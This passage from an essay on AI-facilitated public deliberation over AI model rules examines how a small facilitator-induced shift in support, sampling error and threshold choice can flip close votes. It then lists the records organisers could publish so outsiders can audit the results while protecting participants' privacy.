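In a group of 500, five percentage points is 25 people. Without them, the rule on cultural norms would have 240 supporters instead of 265 and would fail. The rule on payments would have 365 instead of 390 and would still pass easily. A small difference in support can change whether a rule passes, but only when the rule is close to the threshold.

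The direction of the shift matters too. If the organisers knew that facilitation could only have raised support, they could conclude that the rule on medical appointments would fail, because its support without facilitation would be between 43% and 48%. But they can't assume the direction is the same for every rule, since a facilitator that favours cautious policies would raise support for some proposals and lower it for others.

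The check requires an estimate of the change in the share of supporters, not in the average rating. Suppose a facilitator nudges one in five of 100 participants up by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, where a rating of 6 or more counts as support. The average rises by 0.2. If 25 people started at 5, about five of them move from 5 to 6 and support rises by five points, but if only five people started there, support rises by about one point. Popular rules often have fewer people near the middle of the scale, so the same nudge may change support for them even less than the table assumes. Organisers also can't simply use the 5.5-point shift from the charity experiments, because it concerned shares of a budget, not the share of supporters.

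Sampling error adds uncertainty of about 4.4 points for a result near 50% with 500 people, before any correction for group discussion. After subtracting both this and the five-point shift, the rule on logs would still have at least 51.6% support and only just pass. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error but not the shift.

Raising the threshold changes which statements are at risk, but some would still be. At 60%, the rule on logs would be at risk. Collective Constitutional AI used a much stricter cut-off of 0.723, but a statement with 90% agreement in both groups could still have missed it. If agreement fell by five points in each group, the statement's score would drop from 0.81 to 0.7225.

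When a result is close, organisers could repeat the deliberation with different facilitators, or adopt the rule provisionally and set a date to review it. They shouldn't automatically mark the rule as contested in Beltoft and colleagues' sense, which requires a disagreement about values that persists after informed deliberation and belongs to an identifiable part of the public. A 53% result might instead reflect what one facilitator did that weekend.

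### What to publish

Outsiders can't repeat this check with only a list of final percentages. They need to know how the organisers got from the original question to the rule:

| Published record | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Drafts of the question, briefing and proposals, with their authors and funding | Whether the organisers excluded an option or favoured one side |
| Every statement from participants, with each removal, merger and rewording, and the reason for it | Whether different moderation would change the rules |
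| Anonymous individual answers before and after, with group numbers, facilitator versions and the control group | How far opinions moved, and whether the movement depended on the facilitator |
| The AI's instructions, model version, settings and messages | Whether the same system leans the same way in a new test |
| The pilot's results, including its margin of error | Whether the assumed shift is large enough |
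| The threshold and the method of analysis, with proof that the organisers chose them before seeing the results | Whether they picked a cut-off to suit the outcome |
| The sponsor's response to each recommendation, with reasons and a date | What the sponsor adopted, changed or ignored |
| The final rule and tests of the model or product before and after | Whether behaviour changed |

With these records, an outsider can recalculate support for each rule separately for the groups that had each version of the facilitator. If a rule passes under one version and fails under another, the sponsor should not present it as the public's settled view. The outsider can also try a different threshold or restore the statements that moderators removed.

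Some of this is already normal practice. Huang and colleagues released their anonymised data and the code that produced the public constitution, so anyone can see what a list of 60 or 120 ideas would have contained. OpenAI released its participants' answers. The Industry-Wide Forum's organisers had promised to make the findings public, but readers of the announcement are told to contact Stanford for a full briefing.

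Publishing everything would put participants' privacy at risk. In a group of ten, the other members may remember who described a disability or an illness, and could then find that person's private ratings in the data. Organisers can instead publish the ratings with only broad demographic categories, and let independent auditors read the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. Organisers should tell participants about this before they sign up, and the sponsor should not choose the auditors.
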